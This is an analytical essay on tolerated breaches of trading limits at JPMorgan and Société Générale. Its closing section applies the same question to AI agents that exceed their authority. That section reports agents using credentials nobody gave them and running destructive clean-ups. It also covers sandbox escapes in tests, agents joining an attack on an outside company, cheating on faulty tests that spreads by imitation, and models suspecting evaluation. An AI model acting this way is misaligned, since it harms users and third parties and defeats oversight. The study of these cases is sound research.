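*Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) summarizes the investigators' view that executives failed to act despite numerous red flags. Agreeing simply because of the $6.2 billion loss would be outcome bias. A fairer criticism uses only what managers could see by mid-February. The portfolio had pushed the whole bank over one limit and was at more than three times another. It had lost money in January and was still growing.

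### The case for limits that bend

Many risk managers would say that this argument gets the purpose of limits wrong. They think most limits should work like soft limits, so that a breach prompts a discussion instead of forcing a sale.

Managers have good reasons to raise a limit instead of enforcing it. If a desk has to sell as soon as rising volatility pushes it over its VaR limit, it sells when buyers are scarce and prices are poor. Other banks with similar models may be over their limits on the same day, and if they all sell together, prices fall further and push more desks over their limits. A manager who can wait a few days may save the bank a great deal of money and avoid adding to the fall in prices.

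Strict enforcement can also make limits less informative. If every breach leads to a forced sale, business heads will press for limits so high that desks rarely reach them. Traders who expect punishment for any breach have more reason to hide it. Some breaches occur because the limit was badly set, but the bank can discover this only if someone is willing to discuss the breach.

These arguments justify a delay, but they are much stronger when the market caused the breach than when the desk caused it by buying. On 16 January, JPMorgan's managers could reasonably have said that they needed a week to check whether the VaR figure was sound. They could have told the traders not to add to their positions that week, which would not have forced a sale at a bad price or set off a fall in the market.

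The conversation about a breach also has to be able to end in a decision to sell. If the person reviewing the breach will not say no, a soft limit only requires the trader to notify someone. At the CIO, the discussion quickly moved from the position to the limit. Drew and the risk staff discussed whether the credit-spread limit was out of date, which it may well have been, instead of deciding how large the portfolio should be. The final task force report found that the CIO's risk managers had not challenged the traders forcefully enough.

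Repetition weakens the case further. Managers learn something new from the first breach of a soft limit. By the fortieth day of the same breach, they have already discussed it. If they agreed to a larger position, they should set a new limit that they are prepared to enforce; otherwise, the desk should reduce its position. The engineers Vaughan studied at least reviewed the O-rings again after each flight that damaged them. The CIO's credit-spread breach continued from January into April while the excess grew about tenfold, so any judgement managers made in January concerned a much smaller risk.

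The risk of selling at bad prices eventually becomes a reason not to wait, because a desk that keeps buying makes its position harder to sell later. By the time Drew told the traders to stop on 23 March, they held so much of some credit indices that other traders had noticed and were betting against them.

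## Deceived, indifferent or accustomed: what managers knew

JPMorgan's managers could see the positions they failed to cut. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel hid positions worth tens of billions of euros, and closing the last of them in January 2008 left the bank with a loss of €4.9 billion. But his managers had known for years that he made smaller bets that fell outside his job at the bank. Kerviel has said they looked away because he made money, and the bank has said he deceived them. The managers may also have grown so used to small breaches that they stopped thinking about them.

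### Three explanations

Deception explains a breach if the trader hid it because he expected managers to stop it, and they would have done so if they had known. In such cases, investigators are likely to find false records good enough to pass the bank's usual checks, and managers are likely to act quickly once they see the real position.

Indifference is a form of amoral calculation in which managers know about breaches, or avoid finding out, because they expect loose enforcement to earn more than it costs. After a breach, indifferent managers are likely to excuse traders who make money and punish those who lose it. The bank is also likely to leave known gaps in its controls when closing them would hurt revenue.

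Managers may instead have grown accustomed to breaches, which is what Vaughan described as the normalization of deviance. If so, we would expect them to approve breaches openly, give the same explanation each time, and gradually let larger ones pass. Whether a particular breach made money would matter little, because nobody would be weighing up each one.

There was a good deal of negligence at Société Générale, which is different from being deceived, indifferent or accustomed to breaches. The explanation can also differ from one breach to another at the same bank.

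### Why a bank might choose loose enforcement

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made the fullest case for indifference in *Accounting for Greed* (2000), eight years before Kerviel's loss. She asked why rogue trading persists when it can destroy a bank and its managers' careers, and when banks spend millions on compliance. Most commentators blamed faulty controls and expected banks to fix them out of self-interest. Krawiec argued that managers had consciously decided to tolerate some rogue trading because eliminating it would cost them more than tolerating it.

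She first argues that the traders' bonuses, typically 10% to 12% of their net profits, gave them more to gain than to lose from a bigger bet. Money also brought status on the trading floor. Star traders attracted less scrutiny, which let them take larger risks and so keep their status.

Krawiec thought managers had an obvious reason to let a successful trader exceed risk limits, since they share in the rewards, as shareholders do. Their reasons for letting a trader hide losses are less obvious. To explain them, she turned to escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In one experiment she cites, people gave more money to a losing corporate division if they had originally chosen to fund it. A manager who hired and promoted a trader may likewise go on trusting him.

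She also argued that the same culture produces both rogue traders and profitable ones. Banks want traders who are greedy, comfortable with risk and independent, and they pay for those traits regardless of their written rules. A bank that changes this risks losing staff. After large losses in 1994, the investment bank Salomon Brothers began paying employees up to half their income in shares they could not sell for five years. It lost 20 of its 200 managing directors and later dropped the plan.

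Krawiec did not expect the market to solve the problem. Outsiders cannot tell which banks have weak controls until one suffers a very large loss. Shareholders who own many companies may welcome the extra risk. Most of Salomon's customers kept trading government bonds through it even after it admitted entering false orders in customers' names.

Managers and their bank could disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose loose enforcement earns a desk an extra €20 million a year but might lead to a €5 billion loss. The bank comes out ahead on average if the yearly chance of that loss is below 1 in 250. Suppose also that the desk's manager gets 1% of the extra profit, or €200,000 a year, and would lose €5 million in future pay if he were fired. He comes out ahead on average if the chance is below 1 in 25, so he would accept a chance of loss ten times as high as the bank should.

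The argument is weakest where it infers from the persistence of rogue trading that managers chose it. A bank can decide that perfect surveillance is too expensive without wanting, or even knowing about, the breaches that get through. Escalation of commitment is also hard to reconcile with a conscious decision, since people who escalate usually believe their judgement is sound. Krawiec also notes that traders may absorb a bank's norms until these feel like personal preferences, which is closer to habit than to calculation. She called her ideas very preliminary and wanted others to test them.

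### The bets his manager knew about

Kerviel worked on a small desk that traded turbo warrants. These contracts magnify a client's gain or loss when a price moves, and they lapse if the price reaches a set barrier. He was supposed to quote prices for them and hedge the bank's exposure. The desk had an overnight limit of €125 million.

The main source on what Kerviel's managers knew is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report of May that year. It says that from 2004 his manager tolerated bets on share indices and certain shares that were unrelated to Kerviel's assignment and that he opened and closed within the day. From November 2004 the two men exchanged emails about these bets, and the manager sometimes reined him in. The inspectors found no formal record of any limit the manager had set on them.

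Deception cannot explain this, because Kerviel was telling his manager about the bets. Indifference is possible, but the money at stake was modest by the bank's standards. Even in 2006, Kerviel declared only €7 million of earnings. Habit fits best, though the evidence is thin. The inspectors could not question the manager, who had left the bank, and they published no figures showing whether he accepted larger bets over time.

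Intraday bets may even have become part of the job. The criminal charge against Kerviel, in the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris' *Jugement* (2010), lists directional bets (bets on which way prices will move) among the permitted uses of the bank's money, provided they were kept within limits and within the day. The bank's inspectors had described his intraday bets as unjustified by his assignment. If the documents disagree about whether the practice was allowed, the people on the desk probably had no clear rule either.

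### The Allianz trade

In July 2005 the manager discovered that Kerviel was holding about €10 million of unhedged Allianz shares overnight. Overnight positions counted towards the desk's limit, so this was more serious than an intraday bet. Société Générale's inspectors found that the manager reprimanded Kerviel but made no record of it, and missed the fictitious trades Kerviel was using to hide the position.

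Kerviel said at his trial in 2010 that he had bet €15 million on a fall in Allianz shares, according to Slate.fr's *A blunder, very bad timing, and off we went on the Kerviel merry-go-round*. By his account, he hoped to close the bet the same day so that the daily report would not show him over his limit. The price kept rising, so he waited. Three days later bombs went off in London, the market fell and he made €500,000. He told his superior that he had made €200,000.

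The inspection report's timetable does not match this story. In the report, the Allianz position started as a bet on a rise and became a bet on a fall only on 21 July, two weeks after the bombings. Either some of the dates are wrong or the two accounts describe different trades.

Kerviel told investigators that the profit made him want to continue and that there was "a snowball effect", according to the Associated Press' *Societe Generale investigation opens* (2008). In an interview that he later contested, he said that he had been sick in the toilets after realizing that he was profiting from terrorist attacks. When he told a superior, the man replied that 11 September 2001 had been the best trading day in the bank's history, The Independent reported. If the conversation took place, it reveals little about the superior's attitude to limits.

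The managers remembered a much stricter response, in which they told Kerviel off and summoned the whole team to a meeting. Société Générale repeats this in its public defence, *Kerviel case* (2016), and denies Kerviel's claim that the trade led it to raise his personal limit from €1 million to €5 million. It says his limit rose because he had gained experience and moved from the junior limit to the standard one. Even on the bank's account, the breach did not keep him from getting a higher limit.

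The reprimand is some evidence against indifference, since the managers objected even though the trade had made money. But an undocumented reprimand was easy to give, and it is consistent with managers who wanted traders to respect the limit but were not prepared to do much about it. Kerviel's false trades show that he expected someone to object if the overnight position became visible, so from this point deception has to be part of the explanation.

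### Three months without a manager

For the next year and a half the hidden positions stayed fairly small, reaching about €140 million in August 2006. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In the meantime the desk's most senior trader signed off on most of the monthly earnings without really checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main account.

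His hidden bet against German shares grew from about €850 million on 24 January, two days before the manager left, to €5.6 billion by the end of March. None of the three explanations fits these months well, because the desk had no direct manager who could be deceived or grow used to anything. On the evidence in the report, the head of Delta One, the larger group that included the desk, was negligent in not arranging temporary supervision.

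The timing suggests that Kerviel's old manager, though tolerant, had restrained him somewhat. The manager had at least received regular reports and had once caught an overnight position. But by then Kerviel had also spent two years practising his methods, so the vacancy may not have been the only reason he raised his stakes.

### Earnings that his job could not explain

The new manager, Eric Cordelle, had never run a trading desk and had no specific knowledge of trading. He checked each day that the desk was within its €125 million limit, but the figure he used included Kerviel's false trades. He did not regularly consult the database of the day's trades or the system that explained profits and losses. The inspectors thought doing so would have exposed the fraud.

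In Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), the board's own committee was harsher, saying that Cordelle, Kerviel's direct supervisor, had shown "an inappropriate degree of tolerance" towards the intraday bets. Cordelle denied complicity or wrongdoing and joined the bank's criminal action against Kerviel as a civil party, according to the Mail & Guardian.

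Kerviel declared €43 million of earnings for 2007, six times as much as the year before. Of this, €25 million supposedly came from proprietary trading he had started in July. The strategy was to buy turbo warrants that rival banks had underpriced, hedge them with futures, and profit if the market opened low enough the next day to make the warrants lapse.

Société Générale's inspectors rebuilt these trades one by one. Kerviel and a colleague had hedged €916 million of exposure and earned about 0.6% on it, or €5.5 million. Kerviel's share was about €3 million. To make €25 million at that rate, he would have needed more than €4 billion of such trades. A manager could have found the problem more easily by asking why the colleague had made only €2.3 million from the same strategy.

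The other €22 million came from unauthorized intraday bets or from the hidden overnight positions. No manager in the four levels above Kerviel asked for a detailed examination. His declared proprietary earnings placed him 15th among the 143 traders in his division, so he was doing very well but was not a star whose results everybody discussed.

The bank later gave Kerviel's declared profit as €55 million, perhaps because the inspectors' figure left out commercial margins on sales. It said his managers had found this consistent with his activities in a rising market. Taoufik Zizi, a former assistant of Kerviel's, told the court that €55 million was much too large for normal trading in turbo warrants. He said it had been "impossible not to see" what Kerviel was doing, and he thought the managers knew about the directional bets (The Independent's *Rogue trader blames the bank for €5bn loss*).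 The bank had dismissed Zizi for incompetence, so he had a grievance. But the inspectors' calculations support him on the profit, and the inspectors agree that managers knew about the intraday bets.

These earnings are the best evidence for indifference at Société Générale. A manager who suspects that a large profit comes from broken rules has a reason not to ask about it. But the managers also had more ordinary reasons not to ask. Trading volumes had doubled in a year, staff kept leaving, and turbo warrants seemed to be the desk's least risky business. The inspectors published no evidence that a manager suspected the truth and chose to ignore it.

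In October 2007, a risk official emailed Cordelle and the head of Delta One about a breach that had put the desk €10 million over its limit. An attached file traced the excess to three unhedged share positions, €16 million in Deutsche Bank and smaller amounts in two other companies. Without those €25 million of shares, the desk would have been comfortably within its limit. Kerviel himself replied to confirm the breach, and neither manager investigated why he had been holding the shares.

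This was toleration, since both men had the facts and the authority to act. Their motive is unclear. Kerviel was having a profitable year, which is consistent with indifference, but a busy manager might also allow a €10 million excess over a €125 million limit on any desk.

### A profit he could not declare

Meanwhile, Kerviel was betting on a scale that nobody at the bank would have approved. The table shows his hidden positions in index futures. The results come from the inspection report, except for the June loss, which comes from the bank's 2016 statement.

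| Date | Hidden position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2007 | €5.6 billion, betting on a fall | Not stated |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion, betting on a fall | Paper loss of about €2.5 billion |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, betting on a fall | Not stated |
| 31 December 2007 | None | Total profit for 2007 of €1.5 billion |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise | Loss of €6.4 billion when the bank sold |

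The published loss of €4.9 billion is the €6.4 billion lost in January minus the €1.5 billion made in 2007. The bank did not know about that profit until it discovered the fraud.

Most rogue traders hide losses, but Kerviel ended 2007 having to hide a gain twelve times his desk's entire overnight limit of €125 million. Even if the desk had put the full limit into shares that rose tenfold, it would have made only €1.1 billion. Declaring the profit would have revealed the positions behind it. Kerviel said he had already felt "quite intimidated" in July by a gain of €500 million and by how to announce it, according to IESE Insight's *Société Générale's costly trade*, a summary of a business-school case.

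The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that cancelled out his real positions, most of which he deleted before anyone was due to confirm them. He also entered 115 fictitious trades in matching pairs to change his reported profit. In March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million and left his position unchanged. He or his trading assistant booked at least nine temporary accounting adjustments, including one of almost €1.5 billion in January 2008. When staff asked questions, he backed up his answers with seven forged emails.

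The assistant worked in the operations division, which was supposed to be independent of the traders. He entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, and on 31 December 2007 he emailed Kerviel a figure of €1,464,129,513, very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question him because of the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts.

The bank's behaviour after the discovery also supports the view that managers were deceived. On 18 January 2008 senior staff looked into eight strange trades that had upset a calculation of the bank's capital. That weekend someone contacted the bank supposedly on the other side, and the trades turned out to be false. By Sunday the bank had found the full position, which was larger than its capital, and on Monday it began selling it. At the trial, Jean-Pierre Mustier, the former head of the investment bank,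 told Kerviel that he had run risks "no bank in the world could take" (Taipei Times, 2010).

### What Kerviel and the auditor said

Kerviel told investigators that he had come to believe his bosses would close their eyes to his methods as long as he was making a profit. In the same questioning he described the rule as "Not seen, not caught. If you are caught, you are hanged." The Independent published both remarks a few days after the loss became public. The remarks don't fit together well, because a trader whose bosses knowingly ignored his methods would not need to fear being caught or to forge emails.

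Perhaps Kerviel meant that his bosses would overlook what they half knew as long as nobody forced them to notice it. This would explain why he hid the positions yet felt he had their consent. But his managers could not consent to a €30 billion position if they did not know it existed, and Kerviel told investigators that the bank did not know about his positions. The bank quotes this admission and notes that he later changed his defence.

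He also said that he regularly received warnings about exceeding his limits, each followed a few minutes later by a second message cancelling it. He took the cancellations to mean that nobody minded because he was generating cash. But fictitious trades could also have triggered them by bringing his reported position back under the limit.

Maxime Legrand, a former risk auditor at Société Générale, told Accountancy Age in *Rules widely flouted at SocGen* that traders broke the rules and escaped punishment "because they were making money for the bank". He said that junior staff carried out the inspections, and that traders did not take them seriously and hounded them out. Legrand comes closest to being an inside witness to managers' indifference. But he left in 2004, before Kerviel began hiding positions, so his account is evidence about the bank's culture and not about Kerviel's managers.

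### Seventy-four alerts

Between June 2006 and January 2008, control staff sent emails about 74 anomalies in Kerviel's trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs* gives 75, which was an interim count. The inspectors linked 39 of the 74 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. One trade was due to mature on a Saturday, and another, for €7 billion, was booked with a placeholder instead of the other party's name.

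Some of the information reached Kerviel's managers. In April and May 2007, operations staff told the head of Delta One and his boss about anomalies that Kerviel had explained incoherently, and neither reacted. In July the head of Delta One learned that Kerviel's account had twice borrowed €500 million, and asked only whether the loans needed renewing. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about Kerviel's trading, mentioning that he had bought 6,000 futures worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. Cordelle did not follow up on the letter.

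The 74 alerts about Kerviel are less damning than they sound, because they were spread across several departments over about a year and a half and nobody saw the whole list until after the loss. The bank has not published how many similar queries other traders received. Its inspectors later picked out 315 other employees because of unusual trades or warning signs such as untaken holidays and fast-growing profits, and concluded that none had used Kerviel's methods. Some of the signs that look obvious in his case were evidently common among employees who had done nothing similar.

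The clearest evidence of habit comes from the risk department's market-risk staff, who raised 25 of the alerts. They attributed the anomalies to recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems, much as NAB's managers had used unreliable VaR figures as an excuse. Each time, the staff notified Kerviel and his superiors and made sure the figure returned to normal. The staff did not run Kerviel's desk, and nothing in the inspection report suggests that they gained from his profits, so indifference is a poor explanation for what they did.

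PwC, which had also investigated NAB, reviewed the bank's controls for its board. PwC (2008) found that as Delta One's volumes and profits surged, unauthorized practices emerged, "with limits regularly exceeded" and traders smoothing their results or passing them to one another. This suggests that more than one trader's behavior changed over time, as it must have if breaches became habitual. But the evidence is a single sentence in a summary, with no dates or numbers, and PwC based its review on the bank's own inspection. Krawiec would also expect such practices to spread while profits surge.

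Société Générale had a financial reason to present itself as deceived. It received a €2.2 billion tax rebate on the loss, which it could claim only if the loss did not result from failings in its own controls and supervision, according to Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate*. The inspectors' criticisms of the managers are more believable because they went against that interest. Their finding that no manager knew the size of the positions helped the bank, so it needs support from other evidence, and Kerviel's early admission and criminal conviction provide some.

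### What the French courts decided

In October 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data into a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. He lost an appeal in October 2012. In Mediapart's *Key witness who was never heard points to the proof*, a witness whom the appeal court never heard still maintained that the bank must have known.

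France's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the conviction and the prison sentence in March 2014 but threw out the damages. French courts had long awarded victims of property crimes their full losses, even when the victims had been careless. The Court of Cassation abandoned that practice and told the appeal court in Versailles to consider the bank's share of the responsibility. In September 2016 the Versailles court cut the damages to €1 million, about one five-thousandth of the original sum.

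The criminal rulings support the view that managers were deceived about the hidden positions. In the decisions on damages, the courts also found that the bank's failings contributed to the loss. Those findings do not show that managers tolerated any breaches, because careless supervision is enough to reduce an award.

The employment case dealt more directly with whether the bank had tolerated Kerviel's breaches. Under French law, an employer must begin disciplinary proceedings within a set time of learning about misconduct. In June 2016 the Paris labour court held that Société Générale had known Kerviel was exceeding his limits and had waited too long to act. It ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him about €450,000, including a bonus for 2007. The bank replied that the breaches it had seen were tiny compared with the positions he had hidden (Société Générale). In December 2018 the Paris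 appeal court overturned the ruling and held that the dismissal was justified.

The labour court had in effect treated the small breaches and the huge positions as one course of misconduct, so that managers who knew about some of it counted as knowing about all of it. This is hard to accept, because a manager who overlooks a €10 million excess has not agreed to a position larger than the bank's capital.

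### How the small breaches helped to hide the large ones

The tolerated bets made the hidden positions harder to notice. Colleagues and managers knew that Kerviel speculated during the day, so heavy trading in index futures on his screen did not look strange. Someone watching him buy futures at noon could not tell whether he would sell them by the evening.

The known bets also gave his profits a plausible source. Société Générale's inspectors had every record and months to work, but they could not separate his intraday earnings from those of the hidden positions, because he had mixed the two in the same accounts. A manager glancing at a monthly total could not have separated them either. If the bank had banned the intraday bets, any large futures trade that was not a hedge would have been reason to ask questions.

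A trader can also learn which rules lax managers enforce and concentrate on hiding breaches of those. Kerviel learned that he could discuss intraday bets by email, but an overnight position had brought a reprimand, so he concealed his overnight positions.

Krawiec's argument applies only to the small breaches. Managers might gain from letting a good trader take somewhat more risk than the rules allow. They could not sensibly accept a bet that might bankrupt the bank, least of all in June 2007, when the bet was down €2.5 billion. If they chose anything, they chose a loose system in which such a bet could go unnoticed.

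### Telling indifference from habit

Indifferent and accustomed managers are both unlikely to describe their attitude accurately afterwards. The best test would use a bank's full record of limit breaches, including those on desks that never had a scandal. If managers investigate breaches that lose money and excuse profitable ones of the same size, they are responding to money. If they excuse both, habit is the more likely explanation. The comparison would have to exclude losses so large that any manager would react.

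As at NAB, it would also help to know whether the same manager let increasingly large breaches pass over the years, especially if his bonus did not depend on the desk. Kerviel's emails with his first manager might have shown this, since they covered more than two years of intraday bets.

Vaughan's point about penalties suggests another test. If a bank starts cutting managers' pay for every breach they leave unresolved, indifferent managers should become stricter at once, while accustomed ones may keep tolerating breaches.

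Managers' private messages would be the most direct evidence of what they knew. An email from a manager saying that a trader was over his limit but making too much money to stop would establish indifference. The inspectors read the mailboxes of the main people involved for the key periods, though not for every year from 2005 to 2008, and they quote no such message in their report.

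## AI agents that exceed their authority, and how developers respond

Société Générale's managers could plausibly say that Kerviel had hidden his largest bets from them. A company that runs AI agents usually has a log of every command an agent ran, and often the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. These logs show that agents sometimes exceed their authority to finish a task. It is harder to find out whether the people in charge excuse this because the agent finished the task.

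### What counts as overreach

Suppose a software team asks an agent to put a new version of the company's website online by 6:00. The team gives the agent a credential (a password or digital key), but the server that customers use rejects that credential. At 5:30 the agent searches the machine it is working on, finds an administrator's credential that nobody gave it, and uses it to log in. The new site goes live at 5:40 and works.

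This is overreach, meaning that an AI agent acted beyond the scope or permission it had received. The team authorized one credential and the agent used another. It is still overreach even though the launch succeeded. An honest report from the agent wouldn't change that, but it would let someone respond that evening instead of weeks later.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a narrower definition. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judges an agent by how far it "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope. Investigators have to infer what an agent knew from its instructions and written reasoning. If the agent had mistaken the administrator's credential for its own, it would still have exceeded its permission, much as a price rise alone can push a desk over its limit, but METR would not count that case.

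An agent can also do damage without exceeding its permissions. If the team had supplied the right credential and the agent had put last month's version of the site online, it would have made an error in a job it was permitted to do.

Sometimes a person is at fault, as when a contractor with no authority over the server tells the agent to use the administrator's credential. A person can misuse an agent and the agent can overreach in the same incident. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes such a case from a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, asked an agent to keep a secret and then pressed it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, and it raised the idea of resetting the whole email account. When the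 researcher agreed, the agent reset the account and lost access to its mail. The researcher had no right to approve this, but the agent itself had proposed the drastic remedy. The study was meant to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are.

An agent's actions are harder to judge when its instructions are ambiguous, as they would be if the team had told it to do whatever it took to get the site live by six. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an automated check that treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI's coding agents tended to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it.

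Anthropic's rule is the right one for credentials, though it would be tiresome if it covered every temporary file an agent creates. The team could not give away access that belonged to somebody else, however loosely it worded its request.

The website example is close to real cases. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an agent pursuing its own goal, which it said in March 2026 it did not currently see in practice.

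### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often agents overreach in general. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of them, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

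METR's 44 cases are not a random sample, so they do not show that more than half of overreaching agents are deceptive. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the ones it found most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 involve Anthropic's models and three involve OpenAI's, which may mainly reflect how much detail each company publishes. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

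OpenAI's system card is more useful for comparing successive models. The company took the opening parts of real coding sessions, mostly from its own staff's work, and had its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 continue each one from the same point. An automated monitor then graded the models' actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

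Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company, though it described the absolute rates as low. It did not see Sol reach level 4, which it reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the website case. A user had asked Sol to keep a job running, but the job could not read its files. Sol found stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job, all without the user's authorization. In another example, a user approved the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three different ones. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might have been lost.

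OpenAI suspects that Sol overreached more often partly because it was more persistent. OpenAI saw stronger effects when the instructions urged persistence. This is awkward for developers, because customers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle.

Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored from its model Mythos 5.1, and judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, a company running ten million responses a day could have up to 1,000 such actions in that time. The figure excludes any unwanted actions the monitoring missed.

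Models overreach much more often in tests that give them an opportunity to do so. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they should not leave. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported the improvement.

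The drop is large, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, 3.1% is too low an estimate for real work. Nobody has established how much of the improvement this could explain.

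### Impossible tasks and accepted cheats

In the website example, the agent had a deadline and no permitted way to meet it. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company launched tens of thousands of agents in a security experiment. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones that had accidentally received an impossible task.

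METR investigated the same events, and its *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) describes a typical path in which an agent came across the message board and then joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute had switched on internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to see what the models could do, so the tests were harsher than ordinary use.

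Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents see another agent get away with cheating. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code could not pass every test. The instructions forbade the agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rule, which was a mild form of overreach.

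Some agents worked alone, and others could open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, even by cheating. Most of the experiments, including all those in this table, used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap OpenAI model.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
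| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 32% |

Agents may have copied the cheat because it was labeled as accepted, or because they could see in the record how to do it. Vaid's results suggest that both mattered. When he added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents could still see the method, so the label must have made a difference. Seeing the method also mattered, since many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

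Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that had an empty record and was not told this.

Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents warned about the faulty test, 20% cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labeled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

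Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this effect. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid notes that another team found an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. His experiments used only programming problems with one bad test, and in most of them he planted the first cheat himself.

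A Google DeepMind study found something similar without planting a cheat in this way. Fourteen of the 100 agents working on mathematical proofs cheated although they had been told not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that looked there for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

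The July attack is weaker evidence of contagion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to discover the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The board may therefore have encouraged agents that were already misbehaving.

Vaid's experiments studied agents and involved no managers or developers, but they show how tolerating one breach might encourage another. If the software team keeps the log of the website launch as an example of good work, the next agent that reads it may learn that using someone else's credential is acceptable.

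### What users let through

Many agents ask the user for approval before they run a risky command. At half past five, the team might have seen a request to log in with the administrator's credential and clicked "approve" without reading it.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of such requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them.

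A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

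A tester who approves a command without reading it is negligent, like a manager who ignores a limit report, but has not tolerated overreach. Turning off permission requests is more deliberate, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Even then, the user has accepted a general risk without knowing about any particular act.

People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's data that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust".

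This may be because success made users more tolerant, but there are other explanations. Users who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750 sessions, and others may have learned how to change the settings. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They still seem to supervise the agent, but they check fewer actions in advance and step in more often once it is working.

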